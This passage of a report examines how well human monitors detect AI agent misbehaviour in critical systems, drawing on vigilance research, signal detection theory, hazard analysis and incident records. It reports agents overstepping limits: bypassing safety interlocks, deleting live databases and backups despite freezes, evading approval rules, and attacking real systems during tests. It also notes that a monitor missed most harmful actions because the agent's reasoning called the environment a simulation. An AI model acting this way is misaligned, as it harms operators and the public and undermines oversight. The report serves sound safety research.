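# How well human monitors detect misbehaviour by autonomous agents in critical systems

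## What human monitoring of an autonomous agent involves

In human monitoring of an autonomous agent, a person (the human monitor) watches for misbehaviour by the agent and stops or corrects it. An autonomous agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Many of the newest agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can issue commands to other software and change its settings. Monitoring matters most in critical systems, whose failure can kill people, damage property on a large scale or stop an essential service. Misbehaviour here means any action or omission outside what is permitted or safe, whatever its cause. It does not have to be intentional, because an agent that relies on a broken sensor can do as much damage as one that ignores a rule.

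### A pumping station with one operator

In an invented example, an agent runs a pumping station that pushes treated water into a main feeding a town and its storage tank. The agent reads the pressure, the flow and the tank level, starts and stops the pumps, and adjusts their speed to hold the pressure in the main at a target of 6 bar, called the setpoint. It may move the setpoint between 5.5 and 6.5 bar, but needs an engineer's approval to go outside that range. The main may burst above 8 bar. One operator in the control room has a display of the readings and a running list of the agent's commands, and can take over the pumps by hand.

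One night the agent bypasses a safety interlock, a device that blocks an action while conditions are dangerous. This one stops pump 2 when too little water reaches the pump's inlet, because running dry can wreck a pump within minutes. The interlock stops the pump while the tank is low. The agent is supposed to keep the tank full, so it switches the interlock into the bypass mode that maintenance crews use and restarts the pump.

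On another night the pressure sensor sticks at 5.2 bar. The agent speeds up the pumps to bring the reading back to 6 bar, finds no change, and speeds them up again. The true pressure climbs towards 8 bar, although the agent has permission to give each of these commands.

In the third, less conspicuous case, the agent raises the pressure setpoint to 6.8 bar without the required approval from an engineer, because pressure at the far end of town keeps dropping at breakfast time. The pipes hold, but over the following weeks some old joints begin to leak.

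In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partners in several other countries, issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (the equipment that controls physical plant). The *Principles* lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks, and warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of plant without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The invented station therefore gives its agent more freedom than the agencies recommend.

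### Before, during and after

A person can catch misbehaviour before it happens, while it is happening, or afterwards. A legal talk in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives the common names for the first two. A human "in the loop" approves the system's output, while a human "on the loop" watches the system run and can intervene. The EU's AI Act requires something closer to the second for high-risk systems. The talk also covers later examination, when someone contests a result. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also includes the people who design the system, but their work is finished before monitoring begins.

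At the pumping station, an approval prompt would let the operator allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. A prompt that reads "bypass low-inlet interlock on pump 2" would give the operator an excellent chance to refuse. But in the case of the stuck sensor, the agent would propose a higher pump speed and the prompt would show a pressure of 5.2 bar against a target of 6, so an operator with no other gauge would have good reason to press "allow".

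Watching during operation gives the operator more information. They may see that pump speed has risen four times while the pressure has not changed, which no single prompt would reveal. But they have to be looking, and how long they have to act depends on the pump or the pipe.

Later review relies on the trace, the record of the agent's steps and sometimes of its stated reasons. An engineer who reads the trace the next morning cannot save a pump that ran dry at two o'clock, but can put the setpoint back to 6 bar long before the joints fail. Review can also cover more than one event. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from a slower kind in which people look at data from days or weeks of operation and redesign or retrain the system. Such a review at the station might show that the agent has raised the setpoint slightly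 every Monday since March.

Monitoring at one of these moments cannot replace monitoring at the others. Which ones a station needs depends on how long the operator has before the harm becomes irreversible and whether the evidence is visible at the time.

### Noticing, understanding and intervening

An operator who catches a problem has done several things, which nuclear engineers have long treated separately. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) sets out a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to estimate how often people will fail at a safety task. The method distinguishes five functions: detection (noticing cues), understanding (making sense of them), decision-making, action execution and, where several teams are involved, coordination between them. Failure of any function that the task needs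 is enough to fail the task. Xing and colleagues kept all five functions in the 2022 version, which replaced the earlier one.

Each step can go wrong at the pumping station. The operator may never notice the bypass, because it appears as a small flag on a maintenance screen they rarely open. They may notice the flag but assume that a maintenance crew is on site, which is a failure of understanding. Or they may understand that the pump is running dry but fail to stop it, because their login does not let them override the agent or because they hesitate to cut off a town's water on their own judgement. Gaube and colleagues divide the task in much the same way. For monitoring to succeed, they say, the information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to succeed, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a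 workable intervention must exist at that moment.

Finally, a monitor can run out of time. The nuclear method calculates the probability of failure in the mental and physical steps, P<sub>c</sub>, and the probability that the task takes longer than the time available, P<sub>t</sub>. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

Suppose, for illustration, that the operator notices 90% of interlock bypasses, correctly understands 80% of the ones they notice, and takes the right action in 95% of the ones they understand. The operator then takes the right action in about 68% of all bypasses (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95). If the pump also fails before the operator has finished in one case out of ten, the share handled in time drops to about 62%. The detection rate, which is the share of misbehaviours that the monitor notices, is still 90%, so reading it as the share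 of accidents prevented would be a serious overestimate.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring even that first step takes more than counting catches. For each thing the agent does, the monitor either raises an alarm or lets it pass, and the action is either misbehaviour or acceptable. That makes four possible outcomes:

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour (the agent bypasses the interlock) | Hit | Miss |
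| Acceptable action (the agent restarts a pump within the rules) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The detection rate, also called the hit rate (H), is the number of hits divided by the number of misbehaviours. The false alarm rate (F) is the number of false alarms divided by the number of acceptable actions. The base rate is the proportion of monitored actions that are misbehaviours.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that a test of people who check AI-assisted work rewards suspicion if it scores only hits. An operator who flags everything has a hit rate of 100% but is useless as a monitor. The paper also counts blocking an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and says a checker who is uneasy about such an action should take it to the person whose decision it is.

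Signal detection theory deals with hits and false alarms together. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Applied to monitoring, it treats every action by the agent as leaving the operator with some degree of suspicion. Misbehaviours usually produce more suspicion than acceptable actions, but both vary, so their distributions form two overlapping bell curves. The operator raises an alarm whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Their performance depends on their sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It depends separately on their response criterion, written c, which records where they have put the threshold.

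The formulas are short:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve's area to its left. It is measured in standard deviations from the middle, and points below the middle are negative. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The Excel function for z is NORMSINV. A d′ of 0 means that the monitor cannot tell misbehaviour from acceptable conduct at all. A c of 0 means that the monitor has no bias for or against raising the alarm, a positive c means reluctance to raise it, and a negative c means readiness to raise it.

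To compare two operators, we assume for illustration that the agent takes 10,000 actions and misbehaves in 10 of them, a base rate of one in a thousand.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| d′ | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| c | about 0.4 | about 1.3 |
| Misbehaviours missed, of 10 | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms, of 9,990 acceptable actions | about 500 | about 60 |

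The two operators are equally good at telling misbehaviour from normal running, but the second needs much more evidence before raising an alarm and misses half of the misbehaviour. Overall accuracy does not reflect these misses. The second operator judges 99.4% of the actions correctly and the first about 95%, while an operator who never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

The first operator catches three more misbehaviours than the second but raises about 440 more false alarms, so the first is better if a miss is more than roughly 150 times as bad as a false alarm. That is almost certainly the case when a false alarm means a glance at a second gauge and a miss means a burst main, but it may not be when every false alarm shuts off a pump. Fewer than 2% of the first operator's alarms are real, which will frustrate whoever has to answer them.

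A manager can also use the distinction to decide what to fix. If d′ is low, the operator needs better information or better training. If d′ is fine and c is high, a new display may do little, and it makes more sense to look at what happens to operators who stop a pump unnecessarily. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a medical example. In 1949 the radiologist Garland reported that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers later found that differing thresholds were partly to blame. Radiologists then received instructions to go through all the images with a low threshold first, and to re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

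d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal widths as particularly doubtful. Testing this requires monitors to rate how suspicious they are, because simple alarm-or-no-alarm data are not enough. Small samples also cause problems. An operator who catches four misbehaviours out of four has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of misbehaviours, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90, and treats false alarms in the same way. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on sustained attention, includes a third explanation for missed signals, which is that the operator may not have been looking. A person who is daydreaming produces neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter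 threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

### Why people end up with this job

Research on human monitoring began with radar in the Second World War. British aircraft were patrolling the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and their radar observers, though trained and well motivated, missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked for help, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took up the problem, which Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes as how long a person can usefully watch a radar screen. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second and occasionally skipped a step. They missed more of the skips after the first half hour. This was the first laboratory measurement of the decline, which psychologists now call the vigilance decrement.

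By the 1980s, automation had turned many industrial workers into monitors of this kind. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about process plants, explained the problem with this arrangement. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator does the rest, which is mainly to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

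Automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no such preparation time, and the plant is already behaving oddly. Bainbridge also took from Mackworth's work that nobody can keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when they stop working. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

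Bainbridge's more serious objection is that the operator has to monitor a computer that was given the job because it does it better. If the decisions follow fixed rules, the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so no operator can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Good control can even hide a fault. If the town's water main leaks, the agent at the pumping station will speed up the pumps to hold the pressure at 6 bar, and the operator will see a steady 6 bar until the pumps reach their maximum speed.

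Bainbridge's argument that monitoring is impossible is strongest when the operator has no independent standard to check the agent against, and it does not hold in every case. An operator who knows that the interlock must stay on and sees the agent bypass it can catch the violation without out-calculating the agent. To catch the stuck sensor, they need a second gauge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) describe the same irony in modern AI, where people end up overseeing systems meant to overcome their imperfections. But they also cite cases in which operators found the errors of automated systems.

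Agents built on language models make monitoring harder because there is more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast them with older systems that produced a single output, such as a risk score, which a person could examine by itself. An agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and an early mistake can carry through all the later steps. The agent's account of what it did may also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of such systems also wears down the judgement that overseers need, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Much of their evidence for this comes from office work, programming and chatbots, so it is unclear how quickly it would happen to a control-room operator.

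## Deciding what must be caught and how quickly

An operator told only to "watch the agent" doesn't know what to look for. Before anyone plans displays or shifts, someone has to list the agent actions that would be dangerous at that plant, work out what each would look like from the control room, and estimate how long the operator would have to stop it.

### From hazards to a list of events

Safety engineers can already write such a list using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. The analysis starts from the losses that a plant's owners want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then asks when each command that a controller can give would lead to a hazard. The controller can be a person, a computer or, at the hypothetical pumping station, the agent.

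Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it when the plant needs it, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. For the pumping station, the list might begin like this:

| Type of error | What the agent does, and when | What the monitor would have to see |
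|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Starts no pump when the tank falls to half full | The tank level over time, next to the pumps now running |
| Given when unsafe | Starts pump 2 while too little water reaches its inlet | The flow at the inlet, and whether the interlock is on |
| Given when unsafe | Raises the setpoint above 6.5 bar without an engineer's approval | The setpoint, next to the record of approvals |
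| Given when unsafe | Speeds up the pumps while the main is already above 6.5 bar | The pressure on a second, independent gauge |
| Wrong timing or order | Starts a pump before its inlet valve has finished opening | The time of the command, and the valve's measured position |
| Wrong duration | Holds the setpoint at 6.5 bar for weeks after a short morning peak | The history of the setpoint, not just its present value |

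Most of these commands are usually harmless. The agent may start pump 2 several times a shift, and Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The commands become dangerous in particular contexts, so every entry in an STPA list must state the context, along with the controller, the type of error, the command and the hazard. A designer can also use the context to work out what to display, because "start pump 2" looks the same in the operator's running list of commands whether the inlet is full or nearly dry.

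When the agent fails to start a pump, nothing appears in the list of commands. The operator has to see the tank level falling and realise that a pump should be running by now. Software logs can also omit events that a reviewer needs to know about. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four types of error to AI tools that help engineers with hazard analysis. One hazard it identifies is a report that is emailed while validation errors are still unresolved. Another is a call to the language model that the tool never logs, so a reviewer who has only the log cannot find it.

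Leveson and Thomas also insist that the context describe the true state of the plant, not what the controller believes. A good entry is "The agent speeds up the pumps while the main is above 6.5 bar", rather than "The agent speeds up the pumps when it wrongly believes the pressure is low", which describes a cause of the event. An operator also could not use the second version, because they can't observe what the agent believes, whereas they can read the pressure from a gauge.

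An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists. Pump 2 has an interlock, for example, but its entry stays because the listed event would occur if the agent bypassed the interlock.

The analyst then turns each entry into a rule, such as "the agent must not start pump 2 while too little water is reaching its inlet". An operator with the right readings can tell whether the agent has broken that rule, but would find it much harder to judge whether the agent is "behaving safely".

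The operator is a controller too, and can make the same types of error with the stop button. They may fail to take over while a pump runs dry, or take over when the agent is working properly and leave the town short of water. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a flight crew that can switch off the computer controlling an aircraft's brakes. The crew create a hazard if they leave a faulty computer on or switch off a working one when they need its anti-skid function.

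Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but the list of harmful actions is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge of the plant. The agent at the pumping station can give perhaps half a dozen commands, so listing the harmful ones is manageable. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can do so many things that nobody could list every harmful one. For such an agent it makes more sense to list events that cross a boundary, such as connecting to an address outside the company, using a password meant for another job, or deleting data that has no copy. The analyst can describe these events without predicting why an agent would cause them.

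### The time condition

It makes sense to rely on a human monitor for an event only if the monitor can deal with it in time:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to harm

The time to harm is the interval between a misbehaviour and the point after which nobody can prevent its damage. The time to notice also starts at the misbehaviour, so if a warning light comes on ten minutes late, those ten minutes count towards it, however alert the operator is.

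Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a similar calculation used by nuclear engineers. The total time available runs from reactor shutdown to the undesired end state. The time required includes the delay before operators receive a cue and the time they take to work out a response and carry it out. The margin is the time available minus the time required. Because the response time is a median, half of crews are slower, and about half would finish too late if the margin were zero.

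Anyone setting up monitoring should therefore plan for how long a slow operator would take at four in the morning, and should measure that time rather than guess it. In draft guidance on operators' manual actions during a fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for timed demonstrations in which staff perform the actions as far as possible.

In a case that passes, the agent fails to start a pump when the tank falls to 50% full. The town uses 10% of the tank's capacity an hour and starts to lose its supply when the tank reaches 10%, so the time to harm is four hours. An alarm sounds at 30%, after two hours. A slow operator takes 10 minutes to respond, 20 minutes to find out why no pump is running, and 15 minutes to start one by hand. The pump therefore starts 2 hours 45 minutes after the agent's failure, which leaves a margin of 1 hour 15 minutes.

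Most of that time passes before the alarm sounds. If the alarm were set at 15% instead, the same operator working at the same speed would finish 15 minutes too late. Moving an alarm can help as much as training people to work faster, although an earlier alarm will usually produce more false alarms. The NRC describes a US nuclear plant where the low-level alarms on a water tank were set to leave operators a certain amount of time. After the alarm, operators had to take more than ten manual actions to complete the changeover.

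The interlock bypass fails the condition. Suppose that pump 2 is beyond repair after three minutes without water, and that the bypass sets off an alarm immediately. The operator takes one minute to see the alarm, two minutes to check whether a maintenance crew is on site, and one minute to stop the pump. The total is four minutes, one minute too long. A standing instruction to stop the pump before checking for a crew would cut the total to two minutes, but only if the operator is at the control desk when the alarm goes off.

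The nuclear industry has had to decide for decades which actions operators may perform and which must be automatic. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the regulator identified the need in 1978 for a time criterion for operators' safety actions, including a decision on whether automatic action was required. An industry standard that GlobalSpec summarises provides criteria for choosing between operator and automatic action. The pumping station's owner could replace the human monitor by setting a hard limit, adding a delay or making the action reversible.

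A hard limit makes the dangerous action impossible. For example, the owner could rewire the interlock so that only a key at the pump can bypass it. Telling the agent not to touch the interlock is not a hard limit, because the agent may not comply. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to identify the hazards of an agent's tools, then controlling where information can flow between the tools. This is meant to guarantee that unsafe flows cannot occur, whereas a check would only probably catch them. Hard limits also slow legitimate work, since maintenance crews who need the bypass would have to send someone to the pump.

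A delay gives the operator more time to refuse a request. If a bypass takes effect 15 minutes after the agent requests it, an operator who needs four minutes can easily refuse it. But the request should lapse if nobody answers, because otherwise the pump is safe only when the operator is paying attention. Delays are a bad idea for commands that make the plant safer, such as stopping a pump when the pressure is too high.

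Making an action reversible also extends the time to harm. The owner could have every setpoint change expire at midnight unless an engineer confirms it, which would end the unauthorised rise to 6.8 bar within a day. A similar rule could not reverse the damage to a pump that has run dry. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 documented failures of AI systems, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever the reversal depends on. One agent in the study deleted a company's backups along with its database.

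### Who noticed, and after how long

Real incidents give some idea of how long it takes to notice a problem, diagnose it and act. One of the best documented is the failure of an automated order router at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, in 2012. The router sent orders to the stock market without a person directing each one, though it was not an AI agent in the modern sense. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

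In several recent cases, AI agents in cybersecurity tests targeted real people or systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described one in its *Incident Report* (2026). The AI developer Anthropic disclosed three more in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September (Anthropic, 2026).

| Incident | Who or what noticed | How long after it began | Source |
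|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's order router, August 2012 | Senior staff, who saw unwanted positions building up | At the market opening, but stopping the router took about 45 minutes | SEC |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a company's live database, July 2025 | The company's founder | After the deletion was complete | Wang and colleagues |
| A Cursor coding agent deletes the live database and backups of the company PocketOS, 2026 | Nobody in time | The deletion took about nine seconds | Wang and colleagues |
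| AISI's test agents, 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's general security monitoring and, separately, outsiders who saw the harmful code | Up to three days for AISI, which then ended all runs within an hour | AISI |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests, the earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of past test runs | Roughly three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| A fourth incident in Anthropic's tests, January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for an outside evaluator | About seven months | Anthropic |

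At Knight Capital, the first warnings came before any harm. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that routed the firm's orders, and that server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the old function kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that were already complete. The 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

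Senior staff quickly noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but they took much longer to diagnose the problem. The risk display had no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. It did not show account limits, so viewers had to know that the account filling up had a limit of $2 million. Because this account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no procedure for responding to such an incident, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers fail in the same way.

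Knight's ability to meet the time condition depended on which signal its staff used. Someone who read the first email had 89 minutes before the market opened, but someone who waited for the positions to appear had almost no time, because losses averaged about $10 million for every minute the router ran. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking automatic controls, such as a comparison between the orders entering and leaving the router, or a limit on the firm's exposure that stopped new orders.

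Knight's experience also shows the weakness of a list based only on past accidents. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise. The SEC found that Knight's responses to earlier incidents were "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". A hazard analysis might have covered the router as well, because continuing to send orders after the customer's order is complete is a clear case of a command that goes on too long.

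The database deletions left even less time. Replit's agent deleted data despite an explicit freeze on changes. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task with an access token that was meant for managing web domains but could also delete live data. Nobody can notice, diagnose and stop a deletion in nine seconds, so closer monitoring would not have saved the database. A token without permission to delete data would have prevented the deletion, and backups the agent could not access would have made the data recoverable.

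Other cases in the same collection failed at the last step. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, but they did not work. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. At Amazon, an agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

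Wang and colleagues classed 60 of their 695 incidents as visible failures that nobody had a meaningful chance to stop. In 54 of the 60, the AI system was working largely on its own, although such systems make up only about a third of the collection. Wang and colleagues counted publicly reported cases, and they warn against reading the counts as rates. Most of the cases also involve software, and some kinds of damage take longer to develop in physical plant.

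AISI set its agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but on the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

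AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe, but the alarm was set off by unusual traffic across the system's boundary, so it did not depend on anyone having predicted the behaviour. This was partly luck, since an agent that used an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alarm.

Meanwhile, a maintainer of the software project had refused to accept the code. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of the episode, in which another outsider publicly warns that the code is malicious. Unlike AISI's staff, the maintainer could take as long as they liked, because the code could not enter the project until someone approved it. Even so, AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

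Anthropic's agents were doing similar exercises. The company had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they gained access to real organisations' systems. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had noticed. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI, another developer, disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic then found the first three incidents within about a day. The only quick response was automatic. After one agent uploaded a harmful package to a public software registry, the registry's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

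The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but in one of them a monitor may have had only minutes to step in. In that run of 2,074 actions, the agent spent roughly the first 1,800 on its intended target. It found a real company at action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841. If the actions were evenly spaced, a monitor would have had about 7 to 25 minutes to prevent the download, so someone who checked every few hours would probably have been too late.

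The January incident had a more obvious warning sign. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to stop seven more times during the run. "The agent is trying to stop and cannot" would be easy to put on a list of events to catch, and recognising it takes no knowledge of cybersecurity.

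Anthropic's later analysis also suggests that the list should consist of actions rather than the agent's explanations. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the agent that had uploaded the harmful package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

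Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, noted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the test incidents at different organisations had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." That fits the AISI and Anthropic cases, where live monitoring could have cut delays of days or months. It would have helped little in the PocketOS case unless it could also block the command.

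### What incident records leave out

The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so its delays probably understate how long misbehaviour can continue. It also lacks failures that an operator caught within seconds, because organisations have little reason to publish them. Because of these two gaps, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their own collection, incident records cannot provide a detection rate.

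They also leave out much of what an analyst needs to apply the time condition. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two public databases they used records how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether the agent had to pause for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result.

Searching a complete set of past runs is better than waiting for someone to report a problem, but a search can still miss things. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found only three of the four incidents now known, because it overlooked the set of records containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, but it could not have found an agent that did damage without leaving any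 sign of internet access. To measure how much its monitors miss, an organisation has to insert a known number of harmless misbehaviours itself.

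## Keeping watch for rare failures over long periods

Unlike incident records, experiments can provide a detection rate, because researchers decide when failures happen and can count the ones a monitor misses. Most of these experiments predate AI agents. Participants watched simulated radar screens, cockpits, self-driving cars or nuclear plants that nearly always worked, and had to notice when something went wrong.

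An operator at the pumping station might miss the stuck pressure sensor at three in the morning for any of three reasons. They may have been watching since midnight and become worse at noticing things, which is the vigilance decrement. They may have stopped checking the second gauge because the agent has run the pumps well for months, which psychologists call automation complacency. Or they may see that the second gauge disagrees with the sensor but dismiss the difference because every earlier one was harmless. This is an example of the rare-target effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

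The station's log would record a fault and no alarm whether the operator had been watching too long, never checked the second gauge, or dismissed what it showed. A break would help mainly in the first case. In the second, the operator needs a reason to check the gauge, and in the third, a lower threshold for raising the alarm.

### The first half hour

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy in Mackworth's clock test fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Cutting a watch from four hours to two would achieve little, because the operator would spend most of either watch at the lower level. The decline may start sooner in some jobs. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne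 and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding studies in which performance was already worse after 5 to 15 minutes.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what declines during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* describes two papers from that year that applied signal detection theory and reached opposite answers. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people kept their sensitivity but adopted a stricter response criterion, so they reported fewer of the signals they were unsure about. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

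Whether people become less able to detect rare signals over a long watch seems to depend partly on the task. In 1979, Parasuraman had people listen for targets among sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing it with their memory of the normal tone. Hits and false alarms both fell in every group, as they would if people had become more reluctant to respond. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other sounds, fell only in the group that had to compare loudness from memory at the faster rate.

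This suggests a simple improvement to the pumping station's display. An operator who has to remember how fast the pumps were running an hour ago is making the harder kind of comparison. If the display shows the earlier speed next to the current one, the operator can compare them by eye.

It is still unclear how common the loss of sensitivity is. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found some loss in the great majority of 138 conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that people raise hardly any false alarms. If those people become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms, already near zero, barely change, and the formulas wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani instead compared how people responded to signals of different strengths early and late in a watch. They found that people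 became less sensitive, more reluctant to respond, and more prone to lapses, in which they failed to respond at all. When another team applied the same method to a large earlier data set, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses.

The stricter criterion is therefore the better established of the two changes. One explanation is that people start a watch expecting more targets than there are and adjust as they learn how few appear. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. An operator who has just trained on many simulated faults will probably make the same adjustment during the first few quiet nights. The training may still help, because in several experiments people who practised with frequent signals later detected more than those who practised with rare ones, however often signals appeared in the test.

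### Watching a car drive itself

The driver of a partly automated car has much the same job as the pumping-station operator. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for anything it can't handle. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also found the job demanding and stressful, although watching was their only task.

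Greenlee and two colleagues followed this in 2019 with a study of 60 licensed drivers. The drivers had to distinguish cars that had stopped safely from cars that were intruding into their lane or had stopped dangerously at an intersection. Rice University, where one of the researchers worked, reported that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers caught at best about 88 percent of the hazards.

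In Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding*, 117 licensed drivers watched a 45-minute video of an automated drive in which a car came the other way about every two seconds. They had to press a key when they saw an oncoming car cross the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 cars did. The drivers missed 1.3% of these crossings in the first quarter of the drive and 6.2% in the last. The paper gives enough detail to examine sensitivity and criterion separately.

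Mishler and Chen concluded that the drivers had become both less sensitive and more reluctant to respond. Their measure of sensitivity, A′, is questionable because it can fall when only the criterion changes. As a rough check, putting their average hit and false alarm rates into the formulas for d′ and c gives a fall in d′ from about 4.2 to 3.6 and a rise in c from about −0.15 to 0.25. This supports their conclusion, although some of the apparent loss of sensitivity could still be due to lapses.

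These drivers saw a hazard about every 40 seconds. An agent in a control room may go weeks without misbehaving, so its monitor could easily do worse than the drivers.

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues timed drivers' responses to a detection task on real roads. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, sometimes manually and sometimes with the automation on. Performance declined more over time when the automation was on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and Biondi and colleagues attributed the differences between the cars to their interface design. Response times measure how alert the drivers were, but not how many hazards they would have missed.

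### When the automation is usually right

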